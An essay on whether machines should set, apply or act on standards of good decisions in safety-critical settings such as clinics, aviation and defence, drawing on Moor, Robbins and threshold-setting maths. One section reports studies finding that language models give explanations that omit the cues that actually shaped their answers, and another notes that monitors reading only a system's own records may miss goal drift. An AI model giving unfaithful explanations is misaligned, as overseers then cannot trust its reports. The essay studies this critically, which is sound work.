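# Should machines decide what counts as a good decision in safety-critical systems?

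## What it means for a machine to judge a decision

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause grave damage, such as a hospital, an airliner, a power station, a car or a missile battery. People who work in such systems check one another's decisions. A senior doctor reads over a junior's discharge notes, and a co-pilot questions a descent. Machines now do some of this checking. They flag prescriptions, score drivers, block commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits, and sometimes assess other machines' choices. How far should mach­ines go in checking decisions, and should they ever decide what counts as a good one where lives depend on it?

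The philosopher James Moor asked a version of this question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), when his best examples were a checkers program and an experimental adviser on antibiotics. The question is more pressing now because machines can assess far more kinds of decision. A large language model, the sort of program behind chatbots, can read a nurse's notes or an officer's report as written. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board who makes or supervises every operational decision. In defence, Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts a CNN investigation of an error from spring 2026. A US analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.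 Armed personnel had begun preparing to board the ship before an official found the mistake.

In a modest sense of "judging", an evaluator, human or machine, takes a description of a decision, compares it with a standard (the goals, priorities and limits by which people call a decision good or bad) and gives a verdict: approve, reject, flag or score. Some people will object that a machine only calculates and so cannot judge anything. Moor, who took an equally modest view of deciding, replied that deciding in the full sense means looking into the possible courses of action, weighing them and picking one, and that the checkers program did all of this. He also thought consciousness was not essential, because drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

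### Three jobs

A health worker in a small clinic might see a two-year-old girl with a fever, a runny nose and a fast pulse, and think she has a virus. The health worker types her notes, gives the mother paracetamol and tells her to come back if the girl gets worse. Before the family leaves, a machine reads the notes and reviews the decision to send the girl home.

That review involves three separate jobs. Someone has to set the standard by deciding how much risk of a missed illness is tolerable and how heavily a needless trip to hospital should count against a referral. Someone or something has to apply the standard to this girl and produce a verdict. Then someone or something has to act on it, by letting the family go or calling them back.

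A machine can do any one of these jobs without the others. In one clinic, doctors write the criteria, the software compares the notes with them and shows a coloured flag, and the health worker decides what to do. The machine only applies the standard. In a second clinic, the health worker makes the assessment herself and ticks a box marked "high risk", and the machine only acts on it by booking the ambulance and the hospital bed. In a third, the software uses old records to set the balance between missed illnesses and needless referrals, then prints a chart that the staff apply by hand. The staff wouldn't call this machine the decision-maker, but it has set the standard they apply, which determines more than showing a flag does.

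The coloured-flag arrangement already exists. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of a tool called AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics. People wrote the instructions, with explicit definitions of severity. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each clinician's notes and returned green, yellow or red, and the clinician could accept, change or ignore the advice. Expert reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans better with the tool, but treatment failures did not fall significantly. One clinician's story in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) resembles the girl's case. Vyonne Njeri thought a feverish four-month-old had a cold until a yellow box advised her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.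 This single success does not show how many yellow boxes prompted checks that found nothing, but it does show the division of labour, with the software raising the flag and the clinician examining the patient.

People easily credit machines with decisions that humans made. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when managers chose the figure and the criterion and the computer only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority. Moor also separated the *ability* to decide from the *power* to decide. Many people might be able to make a president's decisions well, but only one person at a time has the authority. Evidence that a machine gives accurate verdicts is evidence of its ability, but doesn't settle whether it should have the power to block the discharge.

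Statements of principle often cover one job and leave the rest open. One of the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI from 2017, holds that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions, in the service of objectives that people have chosen. Under this principle, people set the standard for a good decision but may let machines apply it. Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That pledge reserves the action for people, but it would do nothing about an error like the one over the Chinese ship, where people controlled the action and a machine supplied the assessment behind it.

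The jobs of setting a standard and applying it overlap, though. In Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the psychologist Joshua Greene points out that an employer who hands someone a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody", because people take such limits for granted. A machine that applies loosely worded criteria has to fill these gaps, and each time it does so it sets a small part of the standard.

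### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose a pilot with engine trouble can land at once on a short runway, with a 5% chance of an accident, or fly on to a larger airport, with a 40% chance of one. If the options are otherwise the same, landing at once is plainly the better decision. It is still a good decision if the pilot is unlucky and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. A pilot who flies on and arrives safely was lucky, but the decision was still reckless.

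If 100 pilots land at once and 100 fly on, on average 5 of the first group and 40 of the second will have accidents. An evaluator that looked only at how each flight ended would rate 5 sound decisions as bad and 60 reckless ones as good. Outcomes are therefore poor evidence about a single decision. They are good evidence about a long run of similar decisions, and here the accident totals correctly show that landing at once is safer.

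People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Baron and Hershey, this time with 692 participants. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of those who have it. In every version, the man or his physician chose to go ahead. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 among those who read that the operation succeeded and 0.68 among those who read that it failed.

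Most participants said that outcomes should count, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared among the 44 who said outcomes should *not* count (1.71 after success, 0.96 after failure). This was a small group and a single scenario, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A machine that reviews the girl's discharge before she leaves the clinic has one advantage, because there is no outcome yet to bias its judgment.

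### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest machine evaluator is a fixed rule. A heart monitor, for example, sounds an alarm whenever the pulse passes a fixed limit. Rules can also combine many signs. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes a "traffic light" table for feverish children that puts a child with any red feature in the red group, a child with amber features but no red ones in the amber group, and a child with neither in the green group. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it produced a given result.

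A statistical model calculates a score from past cases. It finds which combinations of facts in thousands of records were associated with serious illness, then estimates the next child's risk, say 2%. The score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold above which the machine raises an alarm, rejects the decision or acts.

A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to assess a decision, plan or answer. The method began as a way for one language model to grade another's output. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the judge receives criteria or a scoring guide and applies them to a text. AI Consult does the same with a clinician's notes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, language models appeal to clinics because they can work from free text and adjust to an unusual case, whereas older rule-based tools had rigid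 logic and demanded a lot of data entry. But a language-model judge is less consistent than a heart monitor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of the practice, warns that small changes to what the judge reads may produce completely different results.

All of these evaluators depend on their inputs, the facts they receive about a case. For the girl, the inputs are whatever the health worker typed. A parent's worry and a clinician's sense that "something is wrong" both help to predict serious infection, according to *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care*, but the machine receives neither unless somebody writes it down. A statistical model also depends on its training data, the past cases it learned from. Each case has a label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as "admitted to hospital within seven days". The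 label is often only a proxy for what people care about.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. It can miss a problem by approving the discharge of a seriously ill child, or raise a false alarm by flagging the discharge of a child who is not seriously ill. How often each happens depends on the evaluator and on the base rate, the share of cases in which something is wrong.

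Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children*, show how much the base rate matters. They used records of children under five who had seen general practitioners in England and Wales, worked out each child's traffic-light colour, and checked who entered hospital with a serious illness within a week. Of the 5,032 children with a fever, 16 were admitted with a serious illness in that time, a base rate of 0.3%. The table gives the results for two thresholds, with the false alarms calculated from the published percentages.

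| | Flag red only | Flag red or amber |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill children caught, of 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Misses | 6 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 5,016 other children | about 1,800 | about 4,870 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A machine that approved every discharge would have been right for 99.7% of these children but would have missed all 16 who were seriously ill. Accuracy alone therefore means very little where disasters are rare. The red flag caught most of the seriously ill children, but there were well over a hundred false red flags for each correct one. Clark and colleagues concluded that the system is unsuitable as a clinical tool in general practice. Their figures for misses are uncertain because there were only 16 cases and the old records lacked some of the red features, which may have made the rule look worse than it is.

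Even a more accurate rule can be wrong most of the times it flags a child. *Should all acutely ill children in primary care be tested* cites a rule that catches every serious infection and correctly passes 81% of the other children. Serious infections make up less than 1% of childhood infections in primary care, and even at 1%, only about one in twenty flagged children would have a serious infection.

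Whoever picks a threshold from the table is also setting part of the standard, even if the choice looks like a technical adjustment. Moving from "red only" to "red or amber" catches 6 more children and adds roughly 3,000 false alarms, or about 500 for each extra child caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a false alarm burdens a family and a hospital and on how bad a miss is, which no number of records can settle.

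### Clear and fuzzy standards

According to Moor, how we can tell whether a machine evaluator is any good depends on the kind of standard. Under a *clear* standard, one can sort every decision, or every series of decisions, into correct and incorrect. His example is betting on horses, where the horse either wins or doesn't. The bettor's record is what matters, and one who keeps picking winners hardly needs to explain how. Reasons become important only if the record is missing or nobody trusts it.

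Under a *fuzzy* standard, some decisions resist such sorting. Moor mentions the choice of a career, and a professor's grades. Nobody can count how many of the grades were "correct", but one can ask why this essay got a B and see whether the answer holds up. The fuzzier the standard, the more weight the reasons have to carry. (What the basic goals and values should be was, for Moor, the one thing computers should never decide.)

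He regarded these as two ends of a range, and the decision to send the girl home lies between them. Part of it is clear, since within a week she either turns out to have pneumonia or she doesn't. But at a base rate of 0.3%, a clinic that treats a thousand feverish children a year will see about three serious illnesses, so its record will take a very long time to become informative. The rest is fuzzy, because two good doctors could disagree about whether a small risk justified a night in hospital, or whether the mother could be relied on to come back.

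Moor thought that decisions like this could be judged by the machine's reasons, and he gave MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics, as an example. MYCIN worked from more than 200 explicit rules and could show which of them had led to its advice, so a physician could inspect its reasoning without knowing its overall record. In an early evaluation, specialists found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though even the specialists disagreed about the right treatment in some cases.

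That argument carries over only partly to language-model judges. The reasons MYCIN displayed were the rules it had run. A language model generates its explanation like any other text, and the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* notes that such outputs often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. A health worker who reads a sensible-sounding paragraph about the girl's pulse therefore has less reason to trust the flag than a physician had with MYCIN's rules. She still has to check the paragraph against the girl's condition.

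## Who should set the standard of a good decision

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, did not want computers to act as judges or psychiatrists. In a passage that Moor quotes, he allowed that a computer might reach "correct" decisions in some cases, but thought it would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw the computer as an outsider to human concerns, as a visitor can be to a foreign culture, and thought an outsider's grounds for deciding do not fit the setting where the decision has to be made.

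Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. Strangers judge badly when they know nothing about a place, but they can learn. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat infections even though it never catches one. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, these needn't resemble a person's to work well. If he meant the reasons a computer could give, one can at least imagine a computer that supports its judgments with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice. Perhaps nobody will ever build such a computer, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it was impossible.

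The reply is convincing for the clear part of the feverish girl's case, whether she has pneumonia. It is less convincing for the fuzzy part, whether a small risk of pneumonia justifies a night in hospital. Weizenbaum could accept that the computer is fully competent to answer that second question and still object, and he had already granted that it might sometimes get the answer right. On this reading, his complaint was about who should judge, because a computer with more information is still an outsider and not one of the people who have to live with the judgment.

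### Three maxims and one prohibition

Moor addressed that complaint separately by asking which decisions computers should never make, even if they could make them well. He considered three general rules and rejected them all.

If a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, that benefit far outweighs a doctor's wish to make the diagnoses. A rule forbidding computers to make any decision that people want to make themselves would therefore be too broad. People do enjoy running their own lives, though, and nobody needs a computer to make trivial choices for them.

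Another rule would forbid computers from making decisions that people can make more competently. This seems clearly right for life-and-death medical decisions. But some work, such as certain factory jobs or very long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people do it.

The rule that Moor found most reasonable would forbid computers from making any decision that people cannot override. He challenged it with a 1979 thought experiment about a world in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive far more safely, and the accident rate soars whenever someone overrides them. In that world, locking people out of the controls would save lives. One can accept this thought experiment while denying that any particular car meets its conditions.

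In each case the rule fails because following it would sacrifice something people care about more. Moor therefore proposed judging computer decision-making by its results, asking in each situation whether a computer or a person would better promote our values. But nobody can ask that question without already having some values, so he made one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. Basic goals, for Moor, include promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. Because they are basic, there are no further goals to check them against. A computer that began to promote the welfare of computers at human expense might do it very competently, which would increase the harm.

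If nothing more basic justifies our basic goals, a person's choice of them is as impossible to check as a computer's. This doesn't contradict Moor, who claimed that the goals are ours and that we want computers to work for them, not that people choose goals more skilfully.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same position for today's AI agents. People or institutions keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals, while machines may do the routine work and even the routine checking. Part of the argument is formal. A monitor that reads only a system's own records cannot always tell whether the system has drifted from its goal, because two runs can leave identical records even when only one has drifted. The paper compares this to a reference in a bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so somebody has to search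 the literature.

This shows that the monitor sometimes needs information from outside the record, but not that the information has to come from a person, since a sensor or a library catalogue might provide it. Reserving the goals for people also requires a moral premise, as Li and colleagues accept. They call the question of who may revise a goal normative, and leave society to judge whether the standard is legitimate.

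Moor thought his prohibition would leave computers plenty to do, because people's basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. He may well be right about the goals, but priorities among them come up far more often, because almost every alarm in a safety-critical system depends on how those goals are ranked.

### Where a threshold of 5% comes from

Suppose a model estimates that the girl has a probability p of serious illness, and the machine must either raise an alarm or stay silent. If it raises an alarm, there is a probability of 1 − p that she is not seriously ill, and then the family and the hospital bear the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that she is seriously ill, and then she bears the cost of a miss. Let each cost measure how much worse the error is than the correct verdict would have been. The expected costs are:

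- alarm: (1 − p) × C(false alarm)
- silence: p × C(miss)

Raising the alarm is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, that is, when

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss).

Rearranging this gives a threshold. The machine should raise the alarm whenever p is above

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is p* = 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A girl with an estimated risk of 2% falls below it. The expected harm is 0.98 from an alarm and 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 from silence, so she goes home. The table shows what happens to her, with the same notes and estimate, when somebody picks a number other than 19.

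| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold p* | Verdict on a child with a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no alarm |
| 9 | 10% | no alarm |
| 19 | 5% | no alarm |
| 99 | 1% | alarm |
| 499 | 0.2% | alarm |

A better model would estimate p more accurately, but it would not change the first column. That leaves the question of who chose the number 19.

Sometimes nobody knowingly sets the standard. Many classification programs use a threshold of 50% unless somebody changes it, and as the table shows, this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer who keeps the default has taken the very strange position, perhaps without noticing, that missing a sick child is no worse than a false alarm.

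The formula also works backwards, so any threshold p* implies a judgement that a miss is (1 − p*) / p* times as bad as a false alarm. One can make a similar calculation from a rule's results. A clinic that flags amber as well as red under the traffic-light system, with about 500 extra false alarms for each extra sick child caught, is acting as if a miss were at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Perhaps it is, since a false alarm may mean only an anxious afternoon and a blood test, while a miss may mean a death. But 500 needless visits also fill the waiting room, which can delay care for other patients who are ill.

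The people who might choose the ratio have different reasons to raise or lower it. A software company that fears lawsuits over missed illnesses, and doesn't pay for the hospital beds, has reason to set it high, while a hospital that has run out of beds has reason to set it low. Families are harmed by both kinds of error and probably never see the ratio. Moor worried about this sort of situation. He thought people have a continuing responsibility to ask why a computer should be deciding, and that economic pressure could easily stop them.

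A single ratio also hides moral assumptions. It treats every miss alike, although a miss matters less if the mother will certainly return that evening and more if the family lives a day's walk away. Designers can use different ratios for different families, but then they must make more value judgments. The method also adds up small burdens on many people and weighs the total against a grave harm to one. Someone who believes that no number of lost afternoons can outweigh a child's death will object to adding them up, whatever the ratio.

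Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means, and that the people affected by a system have to deliberate about it. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but the choice between them still matters a great deal. Ratios of 19 and 25 might be on a par. An expert or a machine would then have no correct answer to find, though one could still ask who had a say in the choice. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give those affected ways to shape the criteria. This seems right, but parents, nurses and hospital managers may go on disagreeing however long they talk, so somebody also needs the authority to end the discussion and pick a number.

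If the ratio expresses a priority among basic goals, Moor's prohibition covers it and restricts machines more than he expected. A hospital board, or somebody else with the standing to do so, then has to choose the ratio. A machine can still calculate p, apply the threshold, and show the board how each ratio would have affected last year's patients.

### Should machines only describe?

The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep machines much further away from values. He writes about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain it as the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many proposals for achieving this concern where to put the human supervisor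 or how to make the machine's output explainable. Robbins thinks people should first decide which kinds of output to ask a machine for.

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), Robbins sorts a machine's outputs by the words they use. A *descriptive* term such as "man" or "black bag" only reports how things are. A *thick* evaluative term combines description with judgment. Calling someone "suspicious" might suggest a solitary person in a ski mask who is hanging about and biting his nails, and it also suggests that this is bad. A *thin* evaluative term such as "bad" judges and conveys hardly anything else. Robbins would allow a machine to report that somebody is "loitering" and "solitary", but would leave it to a person to decide whether he is "suspicious".

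He worries about who chooses the facts that justify calling someone "suspicious". If residents of a white neighbourhood keep reporting people to the police as suspicious only because those people are black, the residents do real harm, but others can hold them to account. When an opaque model applies the word, people lose control over which facts count.

In the clinic, this would allow a machine to report that the girl's notes record a fast pulse and no chest examination. It would apparently not allow AI Consult to mark a treatment plan red. It would also rule out most of the verdicts discussed so far (approve, reject, unsafe).

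The line between describing and evaluating is not very clear, though. A woman waiting for a bus may stand around for as long as any loiterer, and calling this "loitering" suggests that she has no good reason to be there. A camera system could instead report that she "has stood in this doorway for ten minutes", but somebody still has to choose that fact from the thousands of true things it could report, and a guard who sees it on a screen will take it as a warning.

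*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) gives four arguments against letting machines make evaluations. The arguments vary in strength, and some count much more against machines setting a standard than against machines applying one.

The objection that nobody can measure how effective an evaluating machine is is serious for a label like "suspicious", where there may be no agreed way to tell which labels were right. It is weaker for a system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are unsafely close. "Unsafely" is an evaluative word, but the authorities have fixed minimum distances, and anyone can compare the warnings with the recorded positions. Robbins could fairly reply that the output is then descriptive, because it only means "closer than the minimum". That reply suggests a use of machines he could accept: people do the evaluating when they fix the minimum, and the machine reports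 whether a case falls short of it. An alarm at 5% can work the same way, since one can check over many cases whether about 5% of the children with an estimated risk of 5% turn out to be seriously ill.

Nobody can check in this way whether 5%, or the minimum distance, was the right threshold. Accident records help, but someone still has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an accident. The argument is therefore much stronger against machines that set a standard than against machines that apply a measurable one. It also applies to people, since universities let professors give grades that nobody can check in this way.

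**Even if machines cannot be moral agents, not every evaluation seems to require one.** According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most people who have considered the question have concluded that machines cannot be moral agents. A heart monitor's alarm is an evaluation that doesn't seem to require moral agency. It means, roughly, that something is wrong with the patient, and people accept it from a machine without a conscience because doctors chose the limits.

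Agency matters more when the machine has to fill in part of the standard itself. Suppose it advises against sending the girl home because her mother seems too disorganised to bring her back. That judgment could wrong the mother, who can reasonably want it to come from somebody who can answer for it. (Responsibility has its own section later.)

**Machines that evaluate decisions could change our values.** A young clinician who reads hundreds of a model's red warning boxes learns from them what an unsafe discharge looks like, and after ten years she may use "unsafe" to mean roughly what the model flags. Written guidelines also change what clinicians regard as unsafe, and that is no reason to ban them. But a guideline is usually dated and issued by a committee, so people who dislike a change know what to contest and with whom. When a company retrains a model, the cases it flags may change without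 anyone having chosen the change.

Keeping a doctor in charge does not answer this argument, because it applies even where a person makes every final decision. The argument's weight depends on how much clinicians' standards actually drift. A hospital could measure this by having the same doctors grade the same old cases before and after a year of using the tool.

**Machines cannot supply the considerations that would justify an evaluation.** We assess an evaluation partly by the reasons behind it. If a guard stops a man only because he is black, the guard judged badly even if the man turns out to be a thief. In his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), Robbins raises a problem with using machines that explain themselves as a solution. If people already know the conditions that justify a decision, AI becomes irrelevant, because they could presumably apply those conditions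 without it. This problem seems less serious now that language models can read ordinary prose. A clinic may know exactly which signs make a discharge unsafe and still want a machine to find them in hurried, misspelt notes.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Language models complicate Robbins's last argument, because they will give reasons for any verdict on request. Researchers call these reasons *faithful* if they reflect what caused the output.

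*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations give the real reasons for their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a cue that should have made no difference. In one version, for example, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user said which answer he thought was right. Cues towards wrong answers reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written explanations argued for the wrong answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the cue.

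Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can run for pages and look sensible while leaving out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into questions and looked at the cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Planted hints are an artificial test, and because newer models have replaced both of these, the figures may not describe what a clinic would use today.

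How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. The health worker wants to know whether to send this girl home. If the machine's explanation is that the girl's pulse is too fast for her age, the health worker can count the pulse and look up the normal range. A reason can be good even if the machine reached its verdict some other way. To that extent Robbins's argument no longer holds, since the health worker has a reason she can assess.

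The clinic's manager wants to know whether to rely on the machine for the next thousand children, so explanations that don't reflect how it decides are dangerous. The machine might turn a flag green because the notes sound confident, while its explanations mention only pulses and temperatures. The manager would never discover this by reading them. She would learn more by rewriting some notes in a hesitant tone, keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the flags change colour. People also give reasons that weren't their real ones, and their colleagues discover this in much the same way, by watching what they do in other cases.

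### Can anyone write the standard down?

If people set the standard and machines apply it, people need a way to convey it to the machines. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible for ethical standards. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can codify what a good person knows. In his view, however carefully people write the rules, a case will eventually turn up in which applying them mechanically looks wrong, and the person who notices this is relying on an understanding of the situation that the rules left out.

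Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They reasoned that if moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, and machines can only follow rules, then machines cannot exercise moral judgment. They added that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan discuss a car with a breathalyser that won't start if the driver has drunk too much. This seemingly sensible rule could stop a woman who has had a few drinks from escaping a violent partner. Her case calls for an exception, but the exception needs limits too, since she might be so drunk that she would probably kill someone on the way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who oppose moral machines and devised the example, took it to show that we often don't know which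 uses of a machine are immoral. Formosa and Ryan draw the opposite lesson. They see no reason to prefer the simple car, which cannot take the woman's danger into account at all, to one that can.

They also argue that machines could learn ethics even if nobody can write it down, just as machines have learned to play Go expertly although people cannot write down how. A "top-down" system follows a moral theory that programmers have coded, such as utilitarianism. A "bottom-up" system generalises from many examples of human moral judgment, and a hybrid combines the two approaches. If learning works, machines are not limited to following rules that people can state.

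The comparison with Go is weak, however, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives the machine a clear signal about how well it played. There is no such signal for whether the car should have started for the woman. A moral machine has to learn from what people said about such cases, including their mistakes. It may copy those judgments well in familiar cases and go wrong in a strange one, which is where McDowell thought judgment was needed. And if a machine learns a standard that nobody can write down, the people who are supposed to have set the standard may not know what it is.

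The objection that machines don't act for the right reasons is stronger for weapons than for clinics. The girl's parents would presumably not care about a machine's motives as long as it spotted the pneumonia, but someone who thinks killing a person demands a certain seriousness might care a great deal.

Formosa and Ryan want only some machines to be moral. A toaster needs only to be safe, and a cash machine can behave honestly because its makers programmed it to pay out the right amount. The moral machines they have in mind would represent moral considerations explicitly and weigh them in new situations, without being conscious. They think safety alone is not enough in certain situations. A robot nurse may have to choose between patients when there is not enough medicine for all of them. If a patient refuses her tablets, insisting would protect her health but override her wishes. A robot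 that only avoids harming people will not rescue someone who falls into a river. Sometimes there is also no time to ask a human, as when a driverless car has a fraction of a second to brake or swerve.

These are good reasons to let some machines weigh moral considerations, but they don't settle who should choose the weights. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should do it. A hospital could decide how heavily a patient's refusal should count against her health, and the robot could apply that weighting to the woman who won't take her tablets. The robot would still be a moral machine in Formosa and Ryan's sense, and Moor's prohibition wouldn't rule this out.

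In one of their examples, a machine may have helped to write part of the standard as well as apply it. Anderson and Anderson claim that their program extracted from experts' judgments a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. But a principle drawn from doctors' past judgments does not bind any doctor until people examine and adopt it, and they might also decide that the past judgments were wrong.

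### Are standards found or made?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling machines morally better than people assumes *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. Formosa and Ryan reply that it does not. In a sudden emergency a human driver acts on instinct, whereas a computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, which would be an improvement by standards people already hold. This reply works for applying a standard. But if somebody claims that a machine's *standards* are better than ours, we need to know what "better" means, and that depends on whether one is a realist.

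For a moral realist, there may be a correct answer, or at least a correct range, for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. People have made terrible moral mistakes, and a machine might make fewer, so a realist cannot rule out in advance that machines could be good at setting standards. But this would be hard to verify, because people can check a machine's moral claims only against their own moral judgment, which the machine is supposed to improve on. If a machine's output were that the ratio should be 60 instead of 19, it would need to include reasons that people could examine and find convincing, which in practice makes the machine an adviser. Even if a machine could find the right ratio, that would not give it the power to impose one.

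Others think standards are made by the people who live under them. On this view, 19 is the right number for a clinic because the people concerned accepted it through a procedure they regard as fair. A machine could survey the parents, point out contradictions in their answers and draft a proposal, but the proposal would have no standing until they adopted it. Dobbe and colleagues similarly ask whether a system can passively learn people's norms or whether people have to enact them. If the norms already exist, a machine can become more certain of them by collecting more data. But most parents have probably never thought about how many needless nights in hospital would be as bad as one missed pneumonia. They may have no view for the machine to discover, and a survey might partly create the opinions it records.

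On an intermediate view, the right standard is the one people *would* agree to if they were well informed and fair-minded. A machine might predict that agreement better than people can. But the agreement never takes place, so nobody can check the prediction against it, which is the same difficulty the realist has.

Realists and those who think we make our standards can therefore agree, for now, that people should set the ratio. They might come to disagree if machines built up a long record of moral arguments that people resisted at first and later accepted. A realist could take this record as evidence that the machines were good at finding the right standards, and might begin to defer to them. Someone who thinks a standard gets its authority from the people who adopt it would have no such reason to defer, because even a very good record would not mean that people had adopted the machines'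 standard.

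## How a statistical model reaches a verdict, and where it goes wrong

A hospital board that has picked a ratio of 19, and therefore a threshold of 5%, still needs an estimate of the girl's risk. A statistical model calculates this estimate from the records of earlier children.

### From past cases to a verdict

The developers first choose a label. No clinic's database records whether a patient was "seriously ill", so they may have to use hospital admission for a serious illness within a week instead. Then they choose the inputs, such as age, temperature, pulse and breathing rate.

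Next, a program fits the model, which means that it searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each sign multiplies the odds of illness by some number. Suppose a fitted model gives a child with no worrying signs odds of 0.002, or about 1 in 500. Being under three doubles the odds, and a fast pulse multiplies them by five. (These numbers are invented.) The girl's odds are then

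0.002 × 2 × 5 = 0.02,

which is a probability of 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%. That is below 5%, so the machine stays silent. If the health worker had also counted the girl's breaths and found them fast, and fast breathing tripled the odds, her risk would be 5.7% and the machine would raise the alarm.

Developers then test the model on records they did not use to fit it. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but a hospital also needs to know how many cases the model will catch and how many of its alarms will be right. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, recommends measuring both at the threshold the hospital will use.

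Even a blank in the record can change a patient's risk score. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model fitted to 46 facts about each of 14,199 adults with pneumonia. The records often contained a zero where staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal. The model gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for a certain blood test, apparently because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy. In effect, the score reflected the doctors' first impressions. This works well as long as people skip a measurement for a good reason. If the health worker didn't count the girl's breaths because the waiting room was full, the blank may lower her risk score just as much.

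### Predicting an outcome is not judging a decision

The health worker chose to send the girl home when she could have referred her to hospital. To judge that choice, an evaluator has to compare what would happen to the girl under each option:

E[Y | do(a), x] − E[Y | do(b), x]

Here Y is the harm that follows, x is what the clinic knows about the girl, a is sending her home and b is referring her. E is the expected, or average, value. The term do(a) means somebody sends children like her home whether or not a clinician would normally do so. If the difference is positive, sending her home is more harmful than referring her.

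An ordinary model estimates E[Y | x], the average harm among similar children under whatever care they happened to get, rather than the expected harm if a child is sent home. Using only data from children who went home doesn't fix this, because clinicians picked those children for looking well. And no record can contain the same child's outcome both with and without being sent home.

The two quantities can point in opposite directions. Here are two imaginary children:

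| | Risk of lasting harm at home | Risk of lasting harm if referred | Reduction from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 10% | 10% | none |
| Child B | 3% | 1% | 2 percentage points |

A model that flags children when their predicted risk of harm at home passes a 5% threshold flags child A, whom the hospital cannot help, but does not flag child B, whom it could help.

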